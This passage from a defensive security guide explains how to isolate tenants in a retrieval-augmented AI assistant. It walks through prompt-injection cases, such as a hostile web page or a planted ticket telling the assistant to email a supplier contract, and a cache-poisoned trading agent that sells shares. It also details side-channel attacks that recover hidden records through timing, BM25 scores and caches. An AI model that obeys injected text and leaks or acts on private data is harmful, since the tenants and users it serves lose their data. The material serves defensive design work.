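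The injection result is also limited, because the probes measured only whether the search returned another tenant's documents. They did not test misuse of documents the user is allowed to read. An attack like the one on the pump page, which emails Alder's own supplier contract to a stranger, would leave the leakage rate at 0%.

### Building the filter on the server

In the following pseudocode, the model supplies the search words and the server supplies everything else.

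```
search(words, session):                   # the model controls only "words"
    token = verify(session.login_token)   # stop if signature or expiry is wrong
    if token.user is blank or token.tenant is blank:
        return error
    if account_closed(token.user, token.tenant):
        return error

    readers = ["user:" + token.user,
               "tenant:" + token.tenant,
               "public"]
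    filter  = (reader_set contains at least one of readers)

    A = vector_search(embed(words), filter, limit = 50)
    B = keyword_search(words, filter, limit = 50)
    shortlist = merge(A, B)

    for each chunk in shortlist:
        if current_policy(token.user, chunk) is not "permit":
            remove chunk from shortlist

    return the first 5 of rerank(words, shortlist)
```

A hostile web page may still cause the model to search for "Birch supplier contract". In an Alder employee's session, that search returns Alder's contracts and public pages, because the search text can't change the tenant filter.

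The test for a blank tenant is needed because query-building code often leaves out a condition when its value is missing, so a token without a tenant could produce a search with no tenant filter. The prefixes "user:" and "tenant:" prevent a customer that registers under the name "public" from having its private files shown to everyone. The filter should also reach the database as a separate parameter, because some keyword engines treat "OR" or a field name in the search text as a command. If the search text and the filter are joined in one string, the text may cancel the filter.

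Arceo and Narsing's system checks permission when a request arrives, before the server chooses a store, and when the store reads the data. It denies access unless a rule explicitly permits it. The repeated checks are useful because a new feature may bypass one of them.

### Private and shared chunks, keywords and reranking

A search for an Alder employee's question has to cover both Alder's private chunks and the scraped pages. The filter in the pseudocode does this in one search, but the far more numerous scraped chunks may take most of the places in the results, even when Alder's own manual has the answer.

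The server can instead search the two groups separately and reserve, say, three places for private chunks. It should still apply a minimum relevance score. Otherwise, a question about public pump standards will bring in three unrelated contract clauses. Vector scores from the two searches are comparable if both use the same embedding model. BM25 scores from separate indexes aren't comparable, because BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and a product name that is common in Alder's files may be rare on the web. Merging the results by rank avoids this problem. A single keyword index for all tenants gives comparable scores, but they depend partly on other tenants' documents, which leaks a small amount of information about those documents.

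Keyword search needs the same filter as vector search. A keyword index lists the chunks that contain each word, so the engine can remove forbidden chunks without missing any permitted matches. If the builder filters only the vector search, the merged list can still include forbidden chunks. For example, a Birch document that ranks first in an unfiltered keyword search for a part number scores 1/61 under reciprocal rank fusion. Any Alder chunk that appears only in the vector list, at second place or lower, scores less, so the Birch document will often be among the final five.

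The reranker should come after the filter. If it received 50 evenly mixed private candidates, only one would be Alder's, so reordering could not produce five. Many operators use an outside company's reranker, and sending it Birch's text to answer Alder's question would disclose that text even if it never reached the prompt. A reranker that is itself a language model could also follow an instruction in a forbidden chunk and change the order of the permitted ones.

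Some systems add the paragraphs before and after each result, or the whole document. This added text needs an authorization check too, because an uploader may have merged files that different people are allowed to read into one document.

### Following links in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph links each chunk to the people, companies and products it mentions. A search can start from the chunks that vector search returns and follow their links to other chunks that mention the same people, companies or products. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but it can bypass the tenant filter.

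Suppose the builder adds such a graph to the example assistant, and Alder and Birch buy pumps from the same supplier. An Alder employee asks a question, and the search retrieves an Alder contract that names the supplier. The search then follows one link from the contract to the supplier's name and another from the name to Birch's price list. The vector search filtered its results correctly, but the code that follows the links is a confused deputy, because it can read the whole graph and doesn't check whose question it is answering.

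*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often this happens in three collections. The table gives the share of queries that returned at least one forbidden item.

| Collection | Groups treated as tenants | Filtered vector search | With graph links | With graph links and a check on each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generated business documents | 4 organisations | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
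| 50,000 Enron emails | 5 departments | 0% | 69.5% | 0% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 4 industries | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

In the first row, which covers only ordinary questions, an average of 16 of the roughly 110 items retrieved were forbidden, even though no attacker had planted anything in these collections. The count includes documents from the user's own organisation that were above the user's clearance level, so not every one was a leak between tenants.

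The rates differ mainly because groups share more names in some collections than in others. However, 93% of test queries still leaked after the deliberately shared names were removed from the generated documents. The name-extraction program had also created links from dates, sums of money and general terms, so two unrelated companies could be connected because both had paid an invoice on the same day.

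The check compares each item's tenant and sensitivity level with the user's rights, and added less than a millisecond. The search still returned about 56 items in the generated collection, compared with 10 from vector search alone. Limiting the expansion to 25 items also removed the leaks without a permission check, probably because the search stopped before it reached other tenants' chunks. This limit isn't a reliable safeguard, since a different graph could put a forbidden chunk among the first 25.

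Shared names are harder to label with a tenant than chunks are. In Thornton's graphs, a name such as the pump supplier's has no tenant, so it fails the check and drops out of the results. In the test, the search followed all links and removed forbidden items at the end, so it kept Alder's chunks even when it reached them through the supplier's name. Stopping the search at every item that fails the check would lose those chunks too.

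Thornton suggests, but did not test, labelling each name with all the tenants whose documents mention it. An Alder search could then pass through the supplier's name, and the permission check would apply only to chunks. This leaves a gap, because the tested system gives the model each name with up to three of its relations. If one of these, such as "supplies Birch's Leeds plant", came from a Birch document, the model would receive Birch's information even if the search returned no Birch chunk. Each relation therefore needs the reader set of the document it came from, and the search has to check links as well as the items they lead to.

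There is little other research on this problem. Xu and colleagues count 19 studies whose main subject is access control or confidentiality, but describe only two as enforcing authorization, one of which is Thornton's. Most of the others use methods such as encryption or added noise. The findings on graphs should therefore carry less weight than the simple reasoning that any step that adds text to the retrieval results needs its own permission check.

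### Revoked permissions

A permission often exists in several copies, and withdrawing one doesn't update the others. Suppose an Alder employee leaves the company at noon with a login token that is valid until six. The token's signature is still correct, so a server that checks only the signature will keep answering the former employee's questions until six. The pseudocode therefore checks on every search whether the account is still open. Contacting the login server takes about 14 milliseconds by Arceo and Narsing's figure, so the added delay is probably acceptable.

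The reader set on each chunk is also a copy. Alder may restrict a contract to its legal team in its own document system, but the chunks in the knowledge base keep the old reader set until the two systems synchronise. If they synchronise nightly, the rest of Alder's staff could still retrieve the contract for up to a day. The last check in the pseudocode prevents this by looking up the current policy for each chunk on the shortlist. This takes at most 100 lookups, compared with 11,000 for checking every chunk before the search.

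This combination errs toward denying access. The final check catches permissions that Alder has withdrawn, but a newly granted permission won't take effect until the next index update, because the filter has already excluded the chunk. That delay is acceptable, since a colleague can wait a few hours for a document. The final check is a form of post-filtering, so it works well only while most reader sets are current. If a reorganisation changes thousands of them at once, the operator should update the index immediately.

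Updating a document's reader set in a shared index leaves its vectors in place. If each role has its own index, the operator has to delete the document from the index of every role that has lost access. Han and colleagues note that such changes affect only a few of the smaller indexes, whereas removing a role's vectors from one large graph can break the links between the remaining vectors and force the operator to rebuild the graph.

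Revocation also has to apply to existing conversations, because text retrieved yesterday may still be in today's prompt. The server can store the identifiers of the chunks used in each turn and recheck authorization for them before building the next prompt. If a chunk fails the check, the server has to remove both the chunk and the model's earlier answers that used it, because those answers may paraphrase the chunk.

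### Missing and wrong labels

The filter should specify who may read a chunk, never who may not. A condition that excludes a list of other tenants, such as Birch and Cedar, lets through chunks with a blank tenant label and documents from any new tenant missing from the list. The condition in the pseudocode rejects both.

Rejecting unlabelled chunks protects confidentiality but makes documents disappear without an error message. If a fault in the indexer leaves 200 of Alder's 1,000 chunks unlabelled, the assistant will answer from the other 800 and may wrongly say that a clause doesn't exist. The database should require every chunk to have a reader set, and the operator should regularly count the chunks that no user can retrieve.

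A wrong label is worse than a missing one, because the filter enforces it. Thornton randomly changed up to 5% of the labels and found no leaks, but the changes were to sensitivity levels, not tenant names.

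## Leaks that remain when the tenant filter is correct

If every label is right and the filter runs on every search, a Birch user never receives an Alder chunk. The user may still learn about Alder's data from search times, result scores, or what the system has saved from earlier requests. The filter controls what a search returns, but the database, the ranking formula and the caches may still use every tenant's data.

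Earlier attacks of this kind could only confirm a guess, such as that a certain name appears in a hidden record. Espiritu and Cash recovered whole records and long passages of hidden text (*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, 2026).

### Why an empty result can take longer

PostgreSQL's row-level security hides the rows that a user may not read. The database can apply the user's query or the access policy first and return the same rows, but applying the policy first is safer. Otherwise, a query that divides by a column could fail on a hidden row containing a zero, and the error message would reveal that the row exists. However, applying the policy first often prevents the database from using an index, so it has to read the whole table.

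PostgreSQL therefore makes an exception for operators it classes as leakproof, such as "equals" and "less than", which have no visible side effects. It may use the index to find the matching rows of all tenants and apply the policy only to those. The total time is then roughly

time(Q, T) + time(P, Q(T))

where Q(T) is the set of matching rows before the policy removes any.

Suppose a Birch user can search the ticket table for a nine-digit account number. If an Alder ticket contains the number, the database checks that ticket against the policy and discards the ticket. If no ticket contains the number, there is no ticket to check. The Birch user gets an empty result either way, but the search takes slightly longer when the Alder ticket exists.

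An attacker can use range queries, such as "less than 500 million", to find one number among a billion much faster than by testing each possibility. Each query halves the possibilities, so about 30 yes-or-no questions are enough, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. To list every number in the column, the attacker keeps dividing each range that contains a match, which takes on the order of |S| log |D| questions for |S| numbers in a domain of size |D|. Queries that combine two columns then show which values belong to the same row.

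Espiritu and Cash tested this on an artificial hospital database with a million patients, in which doctors could see only their own clinic's patients. One doctor's account recovered 99.99% of the social security numbers in 150 minutes, using 40 million queries. Trying every possible number would have taken two billion queries and about 70 hours. In a separate test, the attack started with the values in each column and matched them into 100,000 complete rows in a little over an hour. A rate limit would stop theft on this scale, but it could easily allow 30 questions about one record.

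The strength of the signal depends on how the policy looks up the user's rights. A join policy finds the doctor's clinic in another database table, which takes long enough to measure reliably. An inline policy reads the clinic from a variable stored with the session. The table shows how often the attacker correctly determined whether a matching row existed. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

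| Policy | Measurements of each query | No added load | 50% processor load | 95% processor load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 1 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Join | 4 | 100.0% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Inline | 1 | 72.7% | 57.1% | 50.5% |
| Inline | 8 | 95.6% | 71.9% | 60.2% |

Small error rates matter because one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. If errors are independent, 30 answers in a row are all correct 97% of the time at 99.9% accuracy, but only 26% of the time at 95.6%. An inline policy is therefore much harder to exploit, although an attacker can compensate by taking more measurements. With no added load, accuracy against the join policy was still 99.8% when the attacker was about 3,000 kilometres away, so distance gave little protection.

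Espiritu and Cash closed the leak with two changes. They sorted each index by clinic first and by value second, so that a search stays within the user's own part of the index. They also rewrote the policy so that the database could use the clinic condition when planning the query. The attacker's accuracy fell to between 49% and 53% with both changes, but stayed at 100% with only one.

In the ticket database, the tenant would take the place of the clinic. Every searchable column would need such an index, and searches across all tenants by the operator's staff would be slower. The method also fails for policies with complicated per-row rules, because the database can't turn those rules into a position in the index.

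### Scores that count other tenants' words

BM25 gives rare words more weight. In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines, the weight of a word t is

idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − df + 0.5)/(df + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. Both counts include documents that the user may not read.

Suppose a Birch user uploads a file containing the code name of a project that Alder might be planning. If the name appears in only one of the 60,000 chunks, its weight is 10.6. If an Alder chunk also contains it, the weight is 10.1, so the user's file scores about 5% lower. The search returns only Birch's file, but the user can infer from the lower score that another document contains the name.

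This method requires the attacker to guess the whole word. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete removes this requirement. When a user types the start of a word, the engine looks up the indexed words that begin with those letters, and those words affect the score even if they occur only in hidden documents. An attacker can therefore recover an unknown word one letter at a time, even a password that isn't in any dictionary.

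Some indexes built for autocomplete also store sequences of two to four words. These sequences overlap, so an attacker can join them into longer passages. In tests on company emails, the attack recovered every indexed sequence. It took about four minutes for ten emails and six hours for a thousand, with 32 million queries, many of them sent in batches. The passages rebuilt from the ten emails were incomplete but kept most of their meaning. The tests favoured the attacker because they used a single index that didn't change during the attack. In a busy store, new uploads would alter the counts and cause errors.

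An engine can prevent the leak by using only documents the user may read to calculate weights and complete words. Changing the weights alone isn't enough, because autocomplete would still reveal that a hidden word exists. Separate indexes also prevent the leak, but they need more maintenance and make the weights less accurate, since each word's rarity is estimated from fewer documents. Hiding the scores makes the leak harder to exploit, but the same weights still affect the order of the results.

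Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to all three projects in January 2026. Elastic gave the findings low priority, and the other two sent basic acknowledgements. The researchers think effective protection depends mostly on the choices application developers make, so an operator shouldn't wait for a patch.

### What a chat interface exposes

These attacks are strongest when the attacker can query the database directly. Espiritu and Cash leave open how much an attacker can recover through an application that allows only certain queries.

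The example assistant takes questions in ordinary language and returns a written answer. The model takes several seconds to write each answer, and that time varies by much more than the length of a policy check. The user sees no scores, and a vector search can't test whether a number is below 500 million. The tests covered columns of numbers and text, not vectors, so their accuracy figures don't apply to the vector index. For an assistant with only this interface, a missing filter or a wrong label is a more pressing danger than these leaks.

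Ordinary product features can change this. A ticket page with filters for date and amount sends range queries. A developer interface may return raw scores, a search box may autocomplete words from private documents, and a status line may show that a search took 41 milliseconds. A tool that lets the model write database queries comes closest to direct access, because a Birch user can ask for almost any query and the model may run it. An operator that adds such a tool should treat users as if they had database accounts.

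### Reused prompt computation

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. The server can cache the intermediate results, called keys and values, and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that when prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer arrived after 32.8 milliseconds with reuse and 149.6 milliseconds without it. If tenants share this cache, a fast response reveals that someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

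The server compares prompts in blocks, often of 16 tokens. An attacker who knew nothing about a block would have about 10⁸³ possibilities to try. But Addagada points out that many business prompts follow a template in which only one field, such as an account number, is unknown. The attacker then needs only one request to check whether someone has asked about a particular account, whatever the block size.

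In a retrieval-augmented assistant, the prompt also contains the retrieved chunks. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, built a retrieval system over 48 Wikipedia articles and had an attacker identify which of four chunks another user's question had retrieved first. The attacker was right in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. The test favored the attacker by assuming they knew when the other user had asked, but it still shows that a cache can reveal what another company is asking about, even when the documents are public.

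### Why delays don't hide a cache hit

Sun and Xiao show that holding back the fast response until a slow one would have arrived still reveals the saved time, because the requests queued behind it finish earlier. Model servers work in steps, each with a fixed budget of tokens, and start the next step as soon as one ends. If the server skips part of one prompt, every request waiting behind it moves forward. In one test, when the server reused 1,024 tokens, each of the 16 requests behind that prompt finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can queue their own short requests and time those instead.

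Sun and Xiao measure success as the probability that the attack answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability that it does so when the text isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. With recorded production traffic on one server, the attack scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more, a range that includes the example's 300-token chunk, at loads up to half the server's capacity. Other hardware was harder to attack, and on one graphics card with a larger token budget, the score for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. Spreading requests over four servers without considering what each had cached reduced the score of a single attempt to 0.11 or less, but it also reduced the benefit of caching.

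Using random delays to prevent timing attacks can slow responses substantially. Addagada's simulation suggested that adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds would almost eliminate one timing attack, but Sun and Xiao found that their attack still scored above 0.98 under load with the same noise. Reducing the score to 0.1 on an idle server took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, which would cancel most of the benefit of a cache that saves a fraction of a second.

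Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit. If the operator allows leakage ε, the benefit a tenant gets from text that k other accounts wrote is at most on the order of k × ε. With no leakage, tenants get no speed-up from one another's text, and only the operator can benefit from the saved computation. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separating the cache wherever isolation matters.

### Keying the prompt cache by tenant

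KVGov, the system Addagada proposes, separates tenants by adding a secret value, or salt, to the cache key. For tenant p, the key of the first block is

h₀ = H(σₚ ‖ first block)

where H is a hash function, σₚ is the tenant's salt and ‖ joins the two inputs. The key of each later block depends on the one before it, so the salt affects them all. A Birch prompt then can't match an Alder entry, even if every word is the same.

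Calculating the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. In simulation, the salt reduced the success rate of three known attacks from 100% to 0%, although Addagada notes that both figures follow from the design of the simulation. Clearing the cache after each session instead still let two of the attacks succeed, in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials.

The main drawback is lost reuse between tenants. Adding the salt after the system instructions, which are the same for everyone, would preserve some of that reuse. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are shared, and 63% when 1,500 are. The example would keep less, because its five chunks alone take up 1,500 tokens. However, vLLM, a widely used engine, accepts a salt only at the start of the prompt.

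A Birch user would find these attacks difficult to carry out through the chat interface. Sun and Xiao's attacker sends complete prompts in a rapid burst and limits each answer to one token, whereas the example's orchestrator puts its own instructions and the retrieved chunks before the user's question. Salting is still worth using because it adds little overhead and would protect the operator if the operator later sells direct access to the model.

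Commercial model providers separate prompt caches by organisation, workspace or account, so tenants may share a cache if the operator serves all 50 through one account. The operator should send a separate cache key for each tenant if the provider accepts one. Otherwise, the orchestrator can put a tenant identifier at the start of the prompt. This prevents cache matches between tenants, but it also means they can't share cached system instructions.

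### Stored answers to similar questions

A semantic cache saves finished answers. It converts each new question into a vector, and if a stored question is similar enough, it returns the stored answer without running the model. Like any shared answer cache, it can give a Birch employee Alder's notice period even when no attacker is involved.

An attacker can also plant an answer in the cache. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that this is more serious than planting a document, because the cache sends the stored answer directly to the user. The model can't compare it with other sources first.

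*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such attacks are hard to prevent. A secure hash function gives very different outputs for slightly different inputs, so it is hard to find two inputs with the same output. A semantic cache needs similar inputs to give similar outputs, so that it can match "When can we cancel?" with "How do we end the contract?". The paper's attack, CacheAttack, searches for extra text that moves the vector of a malicious request close to that of an innocent question. The attacker sends the request, the system stores the answer, and the next person to ask the innocent question receives that answer.

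In tests with the open-source program GPTCache, 86.9% of innocent questions matched the planted entry, and 81.1% received an answer with the malicious content. On caching services from AWS and Microsoft Azure, 78% to 88% of questions matched. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses, because text prepared with one model matched in 50% to 87% of cases when the cache used another.

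The damage can be greater if the cache stores tool calls. In a test of a tool-using agent, planted entries matched 90.6% of the time and reduced its answer accuracy from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user asked about market news and the agent sold 5,000 shares from that user's account. The example assistant should therefore never cache a tool call, such as an instruction to send an email.

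A salt gives little protection here. It works for prompt caches because they require an exact match, but two questions can remain similar after the system adds a secret string to each. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single secret for the whole cache reduced the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. They argue that separate caches for each user would stop attacks between users but would typically also produce fewer legitimate matches.

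### Checking the beginning of the answer

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep a shared cache. Before returning a stored answer, the system generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer and compares them with the beginning of the stored one. An attacker can write almost anything in the request, but a harmful answer usually begins differently from the correct one.

This check reduced the share of successfully planted answers that reached the target question from 79%–95% to 0%–4%, while 85% to 93% of harmless paraphrases still found a stored answer. Filtering out requests with unusual wording worked much worse, letting through 65% of one group of planted answers, compared with 80% with no defence. The check took about 69 milliseconds per question, and the cache kept an estimated 73% to 97% of its savings in computation.

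LaCache has weaknesses that matter for this assistant. When the attacker supplied false background information in the request, 14% of successfully planted answers got through. When the request asked for a correct answer first and the malicious text afterwards, 17% of all attempts succeeded. The comparison can also miss a small but important change, because sentences such as "The seal is safe up to 80°C" and "The seal is safe up to 120°C" are almost the same.

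The new answer must also use the right documents. A model that writes 20 tokens without Alder's contract has no source for Alder's notice period, so the system would have to search before every check. LaCache doesn't address timing either, and a fast answer can reveal that someone asked a similar question.

In the example, a separate semantic cache for each tenant is the safer choice. Each stored answer also needs a record of who may read all the chunks behind it, so that an answer based on a document for Alder's legal team doesn't reach the rest of Alder's staff. Sharing answers between tenants is risky even when they are based only on scraped pages, which everyone may read, because an answer also depends on the question, and a Birch user may have written that question to plant a false answer.

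### Choosing what to share

For each shared component, the operator can give every tenant a separate copy, include the tenant and permissions in the key, or accept the risk and record it. The table applies these choices to the example.

| Component | Choice | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket database | Key by tenant, with indexes sorted by tenant first and a policy the database can use in planning | More indexes; slower searches for the operator's staff |
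| Keyword index of private chunks | Separate per tenant | 50 small indexes; less accurate word weights |
| Vector index | Accept and record | Search times may depend on other tenants' chunks |
| Prompt cache | Key by tenant | Little or no reuse between tenants |
| Semantic cache | Separate per tenant, with a reader set on every answer | Fewer matches; a false answer can still spread within a tenant |
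| Model server | Accept and record | Response times show how busy the server is |

Separate keyword indexes are practical here because each holds only 1,000 chunks. The search already merges results by rank, so it doesn't matter that scores from different indexes aren't comparable. An operator whose users rarely repeat questions can leave out the semantic cache.

When the operator accepts a risk, it should record who could learn what, why it considers that tolerable, and which change would require a new decision. For the vector index, it might record that a Birch user could learn roughly how many similar chunks other tenants hold, and that it tolerates this because the chat interface hides search times and scores. The operator would then have to review the entry before releasing a developer interface that returns either.

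## Setting tool permissions for an assistant that reads untrusted text

The tenant filter prevents injected instructions from making the assistant retrieve another tenant's data through search, but it applies only to the search query. The assistant has three other tools, and the damage an injected instruction can do depends largely on their permissions.

### A ticket tool with too many rights

The assistant as first built reads every tenant's tickets through its own account. Suppose a Birch user files a ticket about a leaking pump seal and includes text telling any AI assistant that reads it to find the reader's supplier contract and email it to a certain address. Birch's uploads stay within its own tenant, so it can't put this text among Alder's chunks. But when an Alder employee asks whether anyone has reported leaking seals, the ticket tool searches every tenant's tickets and adds Birch's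 to the prompt. If the model follows the instruction and searches for the contract, the filter allows it because the search comes from an Alder session.

The same account also makes the assistant a confused deputy for Birch users, who can ask it for Alder's tickets by number.

An attack like the planted ticket works on a real product. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant's database account bypasses row-level security, and customers wrote some of the ticket text. The planted instructions directed the assistant to copy private data into a text field that the attacker could see (Supabase, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, 2025), so the attacker didn't need an email tool.

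### Running each tool with the user's rights

The remedy is to run every tool with the rights of the person asking. The server takes the user and tenant from the login token and passes them to the ticket database, which returns only the rows this user may read. A session for the tenant Alder then never receives Birch's planted ticket, and a Birch user who asks for an Alder ticket gets nothing.

Most tasks need only some of the user's rights. An employee who wants a summary of a ticket doesn't need the assistant to send email. The server can therefore narrow the permission for each call:

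rights(call) = rights(user) ∩ rights(task) ∩ rules(tool)

The narrower limit is easy to lose when one component passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorizes an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox contains a payment request, and the orchestrator forwards it to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call.

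*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires the authority for every step to trace back to a person who granted it. For example, the server can issue a short-lived token for each request that names the user, the tool, the permitted operation and the expiry time. Components that pass the work on may remove permissions from the token but not add any.

Deciding which permissions a task needs is harder when an employee types a request in their own words than when they click a "Summarise this ticket" button, which only requires read access to one ticket. The system has to translate the typed request into permissions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats doing this reliably as an open research problem.

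In Progent, a research system, a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With a small open model as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A second attack tried to trick the rule-writing model by describing the malicious action as already authorized. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the researchers tried only one version, and its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey. For an assistant with four tools, a fixed list of permissions for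 each product feature is simpler, and retrieved text can't change it.

### What the user's own rights still allow

Running tools with the user's rights doesn't stop the attack from the pump page. The Alder employee is allowed to read the supplier contract and send email, so the assistant can do both when it follows the injected instruction. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* states that an attacker with a prompt injection can do anything the agent can do for its user.

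Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content.
- It can communicate with the outside.

The example assistant meets all three, and removing any one of them would stop this kind of theft. Without private data, the assistant couldn't answer questions about Alder's contracts. Dropping the scraped pages wouldn't remove all the untrusted content, because the outsider's quotation is among Alder's own files. Outside communication is the easiest to restrict. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such attacks by closing the route that carried the data out. Besides email, links and images can also carry data out.

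The three conditions concern theft, so an assistant that can't communicate with the outside could still close the wrong ticket or save a false note.

### Labelling everything the model reads

Information-flow control lets the assistant keep all three capabilities but restricts how it combines them. The system labels data, carries the labels along as the data moves, and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a version built for AI agents. Microsoft made FIDES available to developers in its Agent Framework (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

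It works as follows:

1. Every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a reader set.
2. When the system combines several items, their labels combine as they do for a summary of several documents: the lowest trust level and only the shared readers.
3. The prompt gets the combined label of everything in it. The model's output inherits this label.
4. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against that tool's policy.

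FIDES has two main policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential tool call, meaning one that could do harm, only if everything that influenced the decision to make it is trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows the assistant to send data only if every recipient may read it, or R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the data's reader set.

The permitted-flow policy limits what an injection can achieve but doesn't prevent one. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send a colleague a misleading message, but not a document the colleague isn't allowed to read. For tools that send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of the two policies to hold. An employee can then deliberately send a private document to an outsider, as long as no untrusted text influenced the request.

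### One request with three actions

Suppose an Alder employee asks whether the seal on the pump page meets the requirements in Alder's supplier contract. The employee also wants the assistant to email the answer to the pump's manufacturer and to a colleague, and to save it as a note. The page contains a hidden instruction to include the contract's prices in any email.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
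|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Alder |
| Chunk from the pump page | Untrusted | All 50 tenants |
| Chunk from Alder's contract | Untrusted, like all retrieved text | Alder |
| The prompt containing all three | Untrusted | Alder |

The model now proposes the three actions, and the code checks each one.

| Action | Only trusted influence? | May every recipient read the data? | Result |
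|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the manufacturer | No | No | Blocked |
| Email to the colleague | No | Yes | Sent |
| Note for Alder's staff | No | Yes | Saved as untrusted, for Alder only |

The email to the manufacturer fails both checks, so the prices stay inside Alder even if the model follows the hidden instruction. The checks would also block a harmless email that said only "Yes, your seal is suitable", because the label depends on what the model has read, not on what it wrote.

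The email to the colleague may contain text that the page owner influenced, such as a link to a fake login page. In tests by Costa and colleagues, the policy let agents send some messages after reading untrusted text if the messages contained no web addresses. The example assistant could use the same rule for internal email.

Whether the assistant can save the note depends on how the builder classifies the tool. The table treats saving a note as sending data to its future readers. If the builder classified saving as a consequential action instead, the trusted-action policy would block it. Allowing the save is reasonable here because the note keeps its untrusted label.

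These checks cover data that the assistant sends directly, but its choice of actions can also reveal information. If it emails the manufacturer only when the contract price is above a certain amount, the email's arrival reveals that the price is above that amount, even if the email doesn't mention it. Preventing all such leaks would make the assistant nearly useless. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, which compares the assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real assistant is secure by this standard if it has no leaks that the imaginary one lacks.

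### What the trusted-action policy costs

If all retrieved text is untrusted, a single search makes the whole prompt untrusted. The trusted-action policy blocks every later consequential action in that conversation. The assistant can still answer questions, but it can't look up Alder's complaints procedure and then carry it out.

Costa and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate tests, the number of injections that succeeded.

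| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks but cut the ordinary agent's completion rate by more than half in three of the four settings. Travel tasks were an exception because many travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text. The zeros in the last column come from the researchers' manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them as blocked actions, actions the policy allowed, or changes to text only.

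GPT-4o is now an old model, and some of the failures came from its mistakes rather than the policies. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1, though a better model still can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a ticket and email the summary to a colleague:

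1. The planning model calls the ticket tool. The system stores the ticket and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as "ticket_1".
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise ticket_1. The system stores the result as "summary_1".
3. The planning model tells the email tool to send summary_1 to the colleague.

The planning model never receives the ticket's text, so an instruction in the ticket can't change the recipient or add another tool call. It can still cause the second model to write a false summary. The policy therefore has to require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, but it can allow untrusted text in the body if the recipient is allowed to read it.

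This division of work is called the Dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, another system that uses it. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. Each value in the program carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which a policy checks at every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues cite published results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, while an undefended agent completed 84%. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

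Hiding text works well when the request alone determines the steps, but less well when the next step depends on what the text says, as in "If this ticket asks for a refund, send it to accounts". Costa and colleagues classed 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and messaging tasks as dependent on content.

For these tasks, the planning model can send the second model a question with a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is too little for an email address or a new instruction. The attacker may still control which answer comes back, so every option has to be one the employee would accept. For example, "send to accounts" and "do nothing" may be safe options, but "issue the refund" is not.

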